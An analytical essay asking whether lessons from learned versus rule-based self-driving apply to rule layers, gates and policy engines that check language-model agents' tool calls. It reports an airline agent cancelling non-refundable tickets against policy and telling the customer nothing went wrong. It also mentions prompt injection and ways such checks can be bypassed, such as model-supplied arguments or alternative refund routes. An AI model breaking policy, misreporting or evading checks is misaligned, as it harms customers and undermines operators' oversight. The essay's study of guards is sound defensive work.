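# Do the Lessons of Learned and Rule-Based Driving Apply to Rule Layers Around Language-Model Agents?

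## The comparison and the terms it uses

Self-driving cars and language-model agents both repeatedly observe a situation, choose an action and observe the result. A car's action is a path along the road or a movement of the steering, throttle and brakes. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts mainly through tool calls, which are requests to run a named function, such as one that cancels an airline booking, with given arguments. Engineers in both fields have to decide how much of the choice to leave to a learned policy (a trained network that maps observations to actions) and how much to explicit rules that people write and can read.

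Self-driving cars have a longer record than language-model agents. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe how engineers spent more than two decades building these cars from separately designed, hand-tuned modules, then turned in 2024 and 2025 towards networks trained on data from large fleets. In agents, the explicit rules usually form a rule layer, a set of rules outside the model that determine whether its proposed actions may run. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, presented what they believed to be the first framework for systematically enforcing such rules, tailored to each user's needs, while an agent works. Because agents have such a short record, people who build them look to cars for guidance, but they draw opposite conclusions from them.

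### How engineers divide a driving system

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the conventional software design as a series of modules, each passing information to the next. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) to detect and classify objects and estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a safe and comfortable path for the car, and control turns that path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

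Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a van is standing still in its lane 60 metres ahead. The perception system detects the van and measures its speed as zero. The prediction system estimates whether the van will stay there. The planner then chooses whether to stop behind it or go round it. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before braking and 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres while braking, or 30 metres in total. An engineer can turn this calculation into a rule that the car brakes when a stationary vehicle is in its lane and the gap falls to 30 metres plus a margin.

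The rule prevents the collision but leaves most of the driving problem unsolved. A car can wait behind a van queuing at a red light because the van will move shortly. If the van has its rear doors open and its driver is unloading boxes, a car that waits behind it blocks the street. Passing the van may require crossing a solid line or following a police officer's hand signals. Each of these situations needs another rule, and the rules start to interact.

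A modular car is not the same as a rule-based car, because not every module has to be written as rules. Perception often relies on trained networks, while the planner has tended to consist of rules. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) judge that these rules are often ineffective given the number of situations that occur on the road.

End-to-end driving merges the modules, at least for training. Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes raw sensor data and produces a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that a training procedure can calculate how a small change in any parameter, even in the earliest stage of image processing, would alter the error in the final plan, and can adjust all the parameters together. In the modular design, each module has its own target. A detection score may count a missed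 car in a side street as heavily as a missed van straight ahead, although only the van matters to the next two seconds of driving, and one module's mistakes compound in the next. Merging the modules makes it somewhat harder for engineers to inspect and debug a single part.

End-to-end driving dates back to at least 1988, when a network called ALVINN steered a vehicle using camera and laser images. Chen and colleagues point out that several leading end-to-end systems still have recognisable perception and prediction stages, with outputs that people can read. These systems train all their stages to improve the final plan.

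### How an agent works and where the rules sit

The two cases are formally similar, as Wang and colleagues' definition of an agent shows. In their definition, *u* is the user's instruction and *s*ᵢ is the agent's state at step *i*. The policy Δ, in which the language model does the planning, selects an action, *a*ᵢ = Δ(*u*, *s*ᵢ). The environment returns an observation *ω*ᵢ, which a perception function Π turns into the next state, *s*ᵢ₊₁ = Π(*ω*ᵢ). The same scheme fits a car if *u* is a destination and *ω*ᵢ consists of camera images.

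The counterpart to the car and the van is an airline's customer-service agent in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers through functions that read and change a database, under a policy written in ordinary English. A customer asks the agent to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The agent looks up the reservation, compares it with the policy, and ought to decline, but sometimes it calls `cancel_reservation` instead. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) explains that nothing stops this call because the function may check only that the reservation exists before it sets the status to "cancelled". No error appears, and the agent may tell the customer that nothing went wrong. When the paper's tests ran gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, on the airline tasks, 78% of the observed failures were silent failures of this kind. *How Strongly Should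 Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that the airline's policy document contains two warnings that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules.

A rule layer closes the gap from outside the model. Reddy and colleagues use what they call gates. A gate is a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

that calls no model and changes no data. When the agent proposes the cancellation, a dispatcher intercepts the call and the gate reads the fare class, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. If the reservation does not qualify, the cancellation function never runs, and the agent receives the reason for the refusal where it expected a result. It can then try something else, such as explaining the fare conditions to the customer.

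Larger systems resemble a policy engine, a program that checks each request against written permissions and prohibitions and returns allow or deny. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write policies in Lean 4, a programming language that can also be used to prove theorems about programs. They build rules from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests such as "this order belongs to this customer", and sort the rules into permits, requirements and forbids. A call runs only if at least one applicable permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable forbid holds, and no check ends in an error. Some predicates check the history, so a rule can require the agent to read a record before changing it. One of their examples of a prohibition is cancelling a non-refundable ticket, which stays forbidden even if the customer has approved it and every other condition is met.

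Designers who put a rule layer in the same place can still make opposite choices about how it handles failure. Reddy and colleagues let the original call through if a gate crashes, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work, while Sankar and colleagues refuse the call whenever evidence is missing or malformed. Rule sets based on the same policy document also differ in size. Reddy and colleagues use four gates for the airline, *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, has ten rules, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports sixteen. The counts are not strictly comparable, because one rule may cover what another system splits into several, but they suggest that "the airline's rules" depend partly on who encodes them.

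### The argument from verifiable autonomy

Ten years before anyone wrote gates for language models, computer scientists associated with the University of Liverpool made a different argument for explicit rules in autonomous machines. They were concerned with certification, meaning how an engineer could show a regulator that a machine makes its own decisions properly.

In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) describe machines whose control is split into layers. In an unmanned aircraft, an autopilot handles continuous control, and a separate component above it makes the large decisions, such as changing destination after a fault. They propose writing the upper component as a small symbolic program with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, and plans for what to do in given situations. A model checker, which is software that explores every possible execution of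 a program, then checks the program against a requirement in formal logic.

This is feasible because the choices are discrete. A vehicle's motion passes through infinitely many states, but the decision component usually needs only whether a sensor value has crossed a threshold, not the exact value. For the car behind the van, the inputs might be "vehicle stationary ahead" and "next lane clear". Two yes-or-no inputs give four combinations at any moment, and *n* inputs give 2ⁿ, which grows fast but is always finite.

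The checker proves a claim about the agent's beliefs, which is narrower than proving safety. The usual safety requirement is □¬bad, "at no time does anything bad happen". *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) replaces it with □**B**¬bad, "at all times the agent believes that nothing bad is happening", where **B** stands for what the agent believes. It does so because nobody has an exact model of the real world, and a theorem about real effects would hide its assumptions in the engineers' model. Assumptions about sensors or motors can be stated openly afterwards to support stronger conclusions. The method was applied to satellites, rescue robots and adaptive cruise control. In the aircraft case, Fisher and colleagues proved that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it also believes that it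 is heading to the right, as the Rules of the Air require. If the sensors miss the other aircraft, the theorem still holds, but the two aircraft may collide.

A 2023 crash shows how a driving system can fail outside its decision component. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser to the US highway safety agency describes how a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. One of the robotaxi's models had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data that located it correctly, so even a flawless decision component would have received the wrong position.

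The design also assumes that the important choices fit into a small symbolic program. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) make the same assumption in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, which covers robots in nuclear waste stores. Their symbolic component picks the next waypoint, and neural networks do narrower jobs such as classifying images. In end-to-end driving and language-model agents, the network makes the important choices instead. Fisher and colleagues had said that they did not consider planning or learning in any detail.

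Part of the argument still applies to the rule layer, which checks choices that it does not make. Sankar and colleagues prove that their program allows a call only when the policy permits it. The proof assumes that the data the program reads match the airline's real records and that every consequential call passes through the program. It does not cover the model's reasoning. The Liverpool work also gave an exact proof about a small component under stated assumptions, but that component decided what to attempt.

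### Two inferences from driving

The inference against rules runs as follows.

1. Learned driving displaced hand-written rules because of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter.
2. The rules in an agent's rule layer are rules of the same kind.
3. Agents face a longer tail than cars, because people ask computers for a wider range of things than ever happens on a road.
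4. So rule layers will fail, or learned models will displace them.

Nebot and Berrio Perez state the first premise directly. They call the space of driving scenarios effectively unbounded, describe engineers who spend years adding rules for situations that human drivers handle by intuition, and cite version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, in which one network replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code. Their case is weaker than their tone suggests. Much of it concerns cars in which a human driver watches the road, stays responsible and can take over at once, so the driver still acts as a check on the network. They also concede that a network trained to imitate human drivers struggles with rare events, as rule-based systems do, and they look to a second stage of training, partly in simulation, to fix the network's weakness.

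The inference for rules is shorter.

1. Serious driverless systems, with nobody at the wheel, keep an explicit check on a learned planner.
2. An agent's rule layer is such a check.
3. So agents need a rule layer.

Wang and colleagues offer the most concrete support for treating the two fields as one. Rules in AgentSpec have a trigger, a condition and a response, whether they apply to a car or to an agent that writes code. One predicate tests whether an obstacle is within a given distance, and another tests whether a command is destructive. In their experiments, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and every violation in a set of scenarios in which a self-driving car would otherwise have broken the law. Driving rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, worked in five of eight scenarios. These results show that rules can stop the cases they were written for, but not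 that agents need rules. The shared format is also weak evidence that the two fields face the same problem, because a destructive command is text that the computer already holds, while the distance to an obstacle has to be estimated.

Both inferences compare the airline's cancellation rule to code in the car, but the two comparisons conflict. The inference for rules compares it to the code that can still overrule the steering, while the other compares it to the code that used to steer the car. The inference for rules also has a further gap. A company may keep a check that it does not strictly need because a regulator or an insurer wants it, so the presence of a check does not show that it is necessary.

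### The comparison in the other direction

In 2023, the comparison was used to apply ideas about language models to cars. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, were responding to Tesla's announced move to a single network. Their paper, *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023), argued that an end-to-end network was neither sufficient nor necessary for self-driving.

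They set three requirements. Society should be able to see and influence how a car trades safety against usefulness, for example how slowly it drives past parked vehicles in case a child runs out from behind them. Engineers should be able to fix a reproducible mistake at once without breaking something else. And the mean time between failures must be extremely long. They argued that a learned system may reach a few hours between failures fairly easily, but that each further tenfold improvement is harder than the one before. This is the long-tail problem, which Nebot and Berrio Perez instead use as an argument against rules.

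For the first two requirements, they pointed to language models, which developers were already combining with ordinary code. Toolformer lets a model call a calculator, and PAL has a model write a program and leaves the computation to an interpreter. They argued that if the builders of language models did not trust a pure network with arithmetic, a carmaker had no reason to trust one with a left turn.

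Mobileye had a commercial interest in the answer, and the language models in question were from the GPT-4 period. The larger problem is that the code served as a tool for the model, not as a check on it. A model calls a calculator for work it does badly, and the calculator cannot block the model's actions, whereas a cancellation gate does none of the agent's work and can block what the agent tries to do. So the trend of 2023 supported combining networks with code, but it was not evidence for putting a check over a network. The tools even created some of the demand for checks, since a model that can call a booking function can misuse it.

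Each field borrows arguments from the other, which risks circularity. Nebot and Berrio Perez also draw on language models, and take from them the reverse lesson that broad training on driving data should produce broad competence on the road, just as broad training on text produced broad competence in language. If writers on cars argue from language models and writers on agents argue from cars, the two fields may seem to confirm each other without new evidence in either.

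### What an argument by analogy needs

An argument by analogy infers that because two cases share a feature, a result seen in the first will also occur in the second. It succeeds only if the feature produced the result and whatever else the result depended on is present in the second case. Cars and agents share many features that fail this test. The former safety adviser writing in IEEE Spectrum stressed that both make statistical guesses about what comes next. That is a fair reason to expect odd failures in both, but it does not show whether a written rule would catch them.

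The inference against rules depends on why planners stopped using them. Nebot and Berrio Perez blame the long tail of rare situations, but they also list the cost of lidar and detailed maps and the labour of keeping sensors calibrated. Chen and colleagues add the conflicting targets of separate modules. The sensor problems do not arise in an airline's booking system. The long tail supports the inference only if it makes the same demand on both sets of rules. The planner's rules had to produce a sensible action in every situation the car might meet, but a rule against cancelling certain tickets does not have to do that.

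To infer that agents should carry a check because driverless cars do, one needs to know why the cars carry one. The reason might be that learned planners make mistakes, as agents do too. It might be that a collision takes a second and cannot be undone, which is true of some tool calls but false of many. Or it might be that the public is entitled to a say in how cars behave, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue, in which case the lesson applies only to agents over which the public has a similar claim.

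Experiments on agents show how easy it is to base a comparison on the wrong feature, even when comparing two agents rather than an agent and a car. Reddy and colleagues found that gates raised the success rate on the airline tasks, where the functions carry out any well-formed request. Gates added little in a retail version of the benchmark, where the functions themselves refuse forbidden changes. A language model chose the actions in both, but the gates helped on the airline tasks because the functions there were permissive. Anyone who had used the airline result to predict the retail result would have expected too much benefit from gates.

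## Rules that choose an action and rules that check one

The argument against rules holds only if the rules around an agent are the same kind as those in the hand-written driving code that neural networks replaced. The driving code chose where the car went, whereas a cancellation gate only checks a call the model has already chosen.

### Planners and guards

A planner is a function from situations to actions,

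π: S → A

where S is the set of situations and A is the action space, the set of all actions the system is able to take. Whatever the situation, π has to return an action, and the system carries it out. Hand-written code can fill this role, and so can a trained network.

A guard takes a situation and a proposed action. In its simplest form it is a function

G: S × A → {allow, refuse}

If C(s) is the set of actions permitted in situation s, the guard allows a proposal a when a belongs to C(s) and refuses it otherwise. Refusal is enough in a booking system, where the reservation stays as it was if no call runs. A car moving at 15 metres per second needs some command at every moment, so its guard usually has to supply one. An obvious candidate is the permitted action nearest to the proposal:

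G(s, a) = the x in C(s) that minimises ‖x − a‖²

The projection of a proposed action a onto the permitted set C(s) is the permitted action nearest to a. If a is already permitted, the projection leaves it unchanged.

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) built a guard of this sort around TransFuser v6, a trained driving network that they left unaltered. The network's command is two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake, which ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). Five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and turning too sharply at speed, each limit one of these numbers. Since no rule limits both, the projection only has to cut back whichever number is over its limit.

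The red-light rule limits the throttle based on the highest speed from which the car can stop before the line. For a distance d and a braking rate b, that speed is √(2bd). If the stop line is 20 metres ahead and the braking rate is 5 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is √200, or about 14.1 metres per second, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second is slightly too fast. The rule divides the difference by a fixed scaling speed to get the throttle limit. If the scaling speed is 5 metres per second, the limit is (√200 − 15)/5, or about −0.17. When the network proposes a throttle of 0.3 and a slight left turn, the rule changes the throttle to light braking of −0.17 and keeps the turn.

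The projection only makes sense if there is a distance between actions. Throttle settings have one, but most tool calls don't. A guard could cut a $600 refund to a $500 limit, though that may be the wrong amount for the customer. If the guard blocks the cancellation of a reservation, there is no "nearest" reservation that it would be sensible to cancel instead. This is one reason rule layers for agents tend to refuse actions rather than correct them.

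### What each role demands of its rules

A rule-based planner has to answer well in every situation it meets. If no rule fits, the car still has to do something.

A guard needs to detect that a proposed path runs into something solid, but it does not have to work out why the van ahead has stopped or whether to pass it. The same test works for a van, a skip or a fallen tree. One of the two detection channels in Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' obstacle rule uses radar to find solid objects without classifying them. In one of their examples, the guard brakes when the network accelerates towards a painted wall that it has mistaken for open road.

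The hard part of designing a guard is to keep it from also stopping too many acceptable actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), separate two requirements. A guard is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it leaves intact any behaviour that already obeyed the policy. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve, because a guard can simply refuse everything. A false stop, the refusal of an acceptable action, is a failure of transparency.

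Even a rule as simple as "do not hit things" takes work to make transparent. A guard that brakes for any object in a fixed box ahead of the car will brake for parked cars at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on a bend. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues instead check a corridor around the network's planned path, and narrow the corridor when the network is already steering round the obstacle. The guard can be this simple only because the network does the planning.

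The researchers tested the guard in simulation on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes covering 17 classes of rare hazard. Each pair stages the same hazard once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar routes, the share completed cleanly rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, and collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%. On the familiar routes, clean completions fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. The guard also made the car slower, and infractions for driving below the minimum speed rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. The success rates are not perfectly comparable, because the unguarded network's come from a public leaderboard and the guarded network's come from the researchers' own runs. Still, five rules that could not have driven the car by themselves appear to have improved its driving. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, however,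 the guard could stop the car but could not plan a better path.

Results on the same benchmark suggest that rule-based planners shouldn't be dismissed altogether. A version of PDM-Lite, a hand-written planner, completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes cleanly, more than any learned system. But it read the true state of the world from the simulator, which no real car can do, and it faced a fixed list of hazards. A planner's job is much harder when the hazards can't all be listed in advance and the information is poor.

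### One cancellation in a policy engine

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, now sells a guard for agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts the traffic between an agent and its tools and checks each request against policies written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, two AWS scientists argue that the language model should be treated as an untrusted actor, because it can invent harmful actions and is open to prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads makes it act against its user's wishes. They reject hard-coding the agent's workflow because that produces a traditional application with a language-model interface. They argue instead that the model should plan freely inside a "safety envelope".

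Suppose an airline uses Cedar, gives the engine access to its booking records, and writes three policies:

- Permit customers to view their own reservations.
- Permit customers to cancel their own reservations.
- Forbid anyone to cancel a non-refundable reservation, unless the airline has cancelled the flight.

A customer, Ana, asks the agent to cancel her non-refundable reservation, K7, for a flight that is still due to leave. The agent calls `cancel_reservation`, and the engine receives a request with four parts: who is asking (Ana), the action (cancel), the resource (K7) and any further context.

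The documentation of Cedar sets out what happens next. The engine evaluates each policy on the request, and each evaluation gives true, false or an error. The permission to view reservations comes out false because the action is a different one. The permission to cancel comes out true because K7 belongs to Ana. The prohibition also comes out true, since the fare is non-refundable and the exception does not apply. The engine then combines the results:

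allow(request) ⇔ at least one permit is true, and no forbid is true

It returns "deny" and lists the prohibition as the reason. AWS has proved by automated reasoning that the order of the policies does not affect the decision.

If the airline had cancelled the flight, the prohibition would not apply and the permission to cancel would let the call through. That permission is needed because, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a forbid policy can never result in permission, whatever its exceptions. If the airline had forgotten to write it, the engine would refuse every cancellation, refundable or not, because it refuses calls by default.

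Default refusal may not stop an action when a policy breaks. If K7's record has no fare field, the prohibition ends in an error and Cedar skips it. The permission to cancel still applies, so the cancellation runs. Cedar's designers chose this deliberately, because if any policy error caused a denial, an application that worked well with 100 policies might refuse everything because of a mistake in the 101st. Cedar reports the error, so the airline's software can refuse the call itself, as Sankar and colleagues' program is designed to do. Before policies take effect, AWS also checks them against a description of the tools, which catches many such mistakes.

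A sound rule about fares also needs a trusted component to look up the fare and pass it to the engine. In AWS's service for agents, conditions can refer to the call's arguments and to details in the user's login token. The call `cancel_reservation(K7)` contains no fare. If the airline added the fare class as an argument, the model would fill it in, and a call with the wrong fare could get past the rule. The login token doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't pass through the model.

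Default refusal also affects how much the rule writer has to foresee. With narrow permissions, the writer must describe everything acceptable, and a reasonable request that nobody thought of becomes a false stop. This is closer to a planner's task, although the writer still doesn't have to say which acceptable action is best. With one broad permission and a few prohibitions, the writer only has to describe what is unacceptable. Two airlines could therefore use the same engine and face quite different long-tail problems, depending on how they wrote their permissions. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, used the broad approach, with one policy that permitted every action and others that made exceptions.

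### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

There is a mathematical limit on what a guard can achieve, however good its rules are. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

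Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. In his definition, if a run σ violates a safety property P, some finite opening part of the run has already violated it beyond repair:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of the run. To stop a bad run, the monitor must act after finitely many steps. It also can't let an unacceptable opening pass and rely on later steps to correct it, because the program might stop before they happen. The monitor can therefore only enforce policies under which later steps can't undo a violation.

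"Never refund the same booking twice" is a policy of this type. The second refund violates it, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the violation. A monitor can enforce the policy by keeping a set R of refunded bookings, initially empty. When the agent proposes to refund booking b, the monitor blocks the refund if b is already in R. Otherwise, it allows the refund and adds b to R. Basin et al. (2012) likewise classify access rules that depend on past actions as enforceable.

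To prevent a second refund, the monitor needs a record of earlier ones. Cedar leaves out stateful operations to keep its policies easy to analyse, so the airline would have to keep that record elsewhere and supply it with each request. The monitor must also recognise every refund. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including those deep in the system. If the agent can issue a travel voucher through a different function, a customer might be paid back twice without a second call to the refund tool.

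"Resolve the customer's complaint" is not a safety property. However long the conversation has gone on, the agent might still resolve the complaint at the next step, so there is never a point at which the monitor can establish that it has failed. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot force the seller to provide it, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

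Adding a deadline can make the complaint policy enforceable, but it doesn't ensure that the complaint gets resolved. "The agent must not make a twentieth tool call with the complaint unresolved" is a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent after the nineteenth call, which leaves the complaint unresolved. If the deadline is in minutes, the monitor can't enforce it, because it can halt the agent but can't stop time. Schneider uses the same contrast to show that some safety properties are unenforceable.

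Most gates for agents block an action and let the agent try something else instead of halting it. Schneider found that this does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also hold actions back and release them later. Suppose the airline requires every refund to come with a cancellation of the same booking. A refund alone breaks the policy and a later cancellation repairs it, so this is not a safety property, and a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce it without also blocking some acceptable runs. A monitor can enforce it by holding the refund until the cancellation arrives and then releasing both. This method fails for actions that need an outside response. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email, which cannot get a reply while the monitor is holding it.

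Ruling out more behaviour never breaks a safety property, so a new prohibition can't undermine an old one. Planning rules have no such guarantee. A rule to wait behind a queue can conflict with a rule to pass an unloading van, and somebody has to reconcile them. The drawback of adding prohibitions to a guard is again false stops, where the guard blocks actions it should allow. AWS gives the example of one policy that permits "Gold" customers to receive refunds under $100 and another that prohibits refunds under $500 for the same customers. Together they block every refund that the first policy was meant to allow. AWS's analysis software can detect this conflict before the policies go live, because Cedar policies translate into mathematical formulas.

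### Cases between the two roles

Some systems, such as guards that substitute their own action, are harder to classify. The projection suggests classifying such a guard by whether its output still depends on what the planner proposed. When C(s) is large, the car mostly does what the network proposed. When C(s) shrinks to a single command, the car does the same thing whatever the network proposes, so the rules are choosing the action. A fixed replacement, which Wang and colleagues' rules can also specify, has to be a good action in every situation that triggers it, so the rule writer has to do the planner's job for those situations. Full braking, for example, suits a child in the road but may cause a collision on a motorway.

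Rules can also score a learned planner's proposals. Suppose a network offers three paths round the van, and hand-written rules award points for clearance, comfort and legality. The rules act as a guard if they only reject illegal paths, but if they also rank the legal ones, they help choose the action. Someone then has to decide how much an extra half-metre of clearance is worth against a harder turn, and that weighting has to work on every street. A bad weighting does limited harm, though, because the rules can only pick a path that the network has proposed.

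An arbiter, such as the one Nvidia uses, switches between two complete planners. The switch is a guard, since it only has to recognise when the main planner's proposal is unacceptable. But the backup planner has to take over from whatever position the car is in. If it is hand-written, the long-tail objection applies in full, unless it has an easier task such as pulling over. An airline can avoid this problem by making a human employee the backup.

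A guard can also rely on learned components. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policies can include the results of trained classifiers, which score text for things like violent content or prompt injection. Jinno tested a policy that forbids a request when its violence score exceeds 0.2. The policy blocked a death threat in English, but in one set-up it blocked a violent sentence in Japanese only three times out of four, probably because the score fluctuated around the threshold. The Cedar rule is still exact, but one of its inputs is now an estimate. Nobody can prove that such a guard will stop every threat, so the airline has to measure its error rate as it would for any learned system. The guard also has its own long tail of ways people can phrase a threat.

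### How much of the inference against rules is left

In cars, neural networks replaced planning code. The nearest equivalent in an agent is the hard-coded workflow, in which a programmer fixes each step in advance. AWS rejects such workflows for a similar reason, which is that they can't adapt. The evidence from driving may well support using a language model as the planner, but it has little bearing on a policy that stops the model from cancelling a non-refundable ticket. The second premise of the inference is false for rule layers that only allow or refuse actions, so it does not follow that they will be replaced as the old planners were.

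The inference still partly holds where a rule layer does some of the planner's job, whether by substituting a fixed action, ranking options by weighted scores, or switching to a hand-written backup. A layer that refuses everything except a narrow set of permitted actions is a partial case, because its author has to anticipate every acceptable action.

Rare situations could still count against guards for a different reason. They will include harmful calls that no prohibition describes and harmless calls that a prohibition covers by accident. How often this happens has to be measured on guards and can't be inferred from the decline of rule-based planners. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' result is evidence against this concern, since their guard helped on unfamiliar routes and slightly worsened performance on familiar ones. But their central rules rest on stopping distances, which are the same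 whether the obstacle is a van or a fallen tree. An airline's refund rules have no such physical basis, and the airline may want to make an exception for an unusual customer.

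## What the driving contest has shown so far

The argument against rules depends on the claim that networks displaced hand-written planners because of the long tail of rare situations. The argument for rules relies on companies with driverless cars keeping an explicit check on the network. Companies have disclosed enough about their systems to test both claims roughly. Researchers have also run experiments that swap one kind of planner for another or add a guard to a network that had none.

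### Tesla's reasons for giving up planning code

Tesla is the clearest case of a company that removed hand-written planning code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, explained why in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). Tesla used to build separate modules because engineers could debug them more easily. It now feeds raw camera video and other sensor data into one large network, which produces the next action. The network can also output the positions of vehicles, road edges and traffic lights. Engineers use these outputs for training and debugging, but only the steering and acceleration commands control the car.

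Elluswamy's main reason is that human values are hard to write as code. The earlier car, for example, is travelling at 15 metres per second with a stationary van 60 metres ahead. If it brakes at once, it needs a steady deceleration of 15²/(2 × 60), or about 1.9 metres per second squared, to stop in time. If it waits until the gap is 30 metres, it needs 3.75. Both choices avoid the van, so a rule about stopping distances gives no basis for choosing between them. Braking late saves time but is uncomfortable, and he says the right balance changes with speed and situation.

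In a later talk, *Ashok Elluswamy: Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he also uses the example of a large puddle on a two-way road. If one rule kept the car out of the oncoming lane and another kept it out of puddles, engineers would have to weigh driving through the puddle against entering the oncoming lane. The answer would also depend on whether a car is coming and how far ahead the cameras can see. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, quotes him calling such choices "mini-trolley problems" and saying that a network trained on human driving learns human values from it.

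Elluswamy's other main complaint is about the boundaries between modules. A perception module reduces the camera images to something like a list of objects, and whatever it leaves out never reaches the planner. He shows a car waiting for chickens to cross a road. Small leg movements indicate whether the birds mean to cross, and he doubts that anyone wants to build a "chicken leg detector" to pass that information on.

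The blogger qwagrox quotes a written version of the argument, in which Elluswamy adds that a network scales easily to the long tail of rare situations and that its computing time is predictable. He also says the approach fits the "bitter lesson", that general methods with more data and computing power tend to beat hand-built knowledge. Rare situations are therefore only one of several reasons why rules lost, even at Tesla. The point about values applies to ordinary braking on every trip, and the point about module boundaries would count equally against a learned planner that received only a list of objects.

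These reasons support an engineering choice but don't measure its results. Elluswamy's clips show scenes the network handled well, without figures for how often the old code would have failed in them. qwagrox objects that a network may learn the wrong cause. For example, it might learn to brake whenever the car in front shows its brake lights, even though the human drivers in its training data were mostly braking for a red light further ahead.

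Elluswamy acknowledges that danger. He estimates that the network has to turn 30 seconds of input, about two billion tokens (small units of data), into roughly two numbers. The network could easily base those numbers on something irrelevant. To counter this, Tesla searches for rare and instructive cases among the 500 years of driving that its customers' cars can produce each day, and trains the network on them.

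### What Waymo merged and what it kept

Waymo, Tesla's main rival, runs robotaxis in several US cities. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, recommends fewer and larger models so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. At first, this looks like agreement with Tesla and a concession that hand-written rules have lost.

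In the passage, Thirumalai is describing only the industry's early habit of building separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turns green. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, based on an interview with him, calls Waymo's early components specialised models. By that account, Waymo merged many small models into a few large ones, which is little evidence of how well hand-written planning rules had worked.

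The same post defends other knowledge that people supply in advance. It calls detailed maps "a powerful 'prior'" and describes limits from physics and traffic law that every planned path must stay within. So Waymo no longer specifies which features of a scene matter, but it still gives the car a map and these limits.

### Sixteen textbook planners on one network's perception

Company statements can't show whether a network plans better than rules do, because a company that replaces its planner usually changes its perception, training data and computers too. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, changed only the planner. Look took UniAD, an influential academic end-to-end model from 2023 with readable intermediate outputs, and kept it from learning any further. The model processed every camera frame as usual, but a hand-written planner produced the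 final plan.

Each hand-written planner received the objects UniAD detected, UniAD's forecasts of their movements over the next six seconds and its estimate of where the road was. It also received the car's own motion and a command to go left, right or straight on. None had a detailed map. Each returned a plan in the same form as UniAD's, six points half a second apart, and the same controller followed it.

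A textbook planner splits the job in two. One part finds a path:

- The reference line follows the road and ignores obstacles.
- A* lays a half-metre grid over the scene, blocks the cells near stationary obstacles and finds the cheapest route through the rest.
- Hybrid A* searches over headings as well as positions, so it only produces curves that a car can steer.
- RRT* grows a tree of randomly sampled curves towards the goal.

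The other part decides how to move along the path:

- A lattice planner generates many candidate movements and keeps the cheapest one that avoids a collision.
- Trajectory optimisation adjusts the controls of a simple model of the car over three seconds to reduce a total cost, which covers discomfort, speed, distance from the path and closeness to other vehicles.
- An s–t search keeps the path fixed and only chooses how fast to travel along it.
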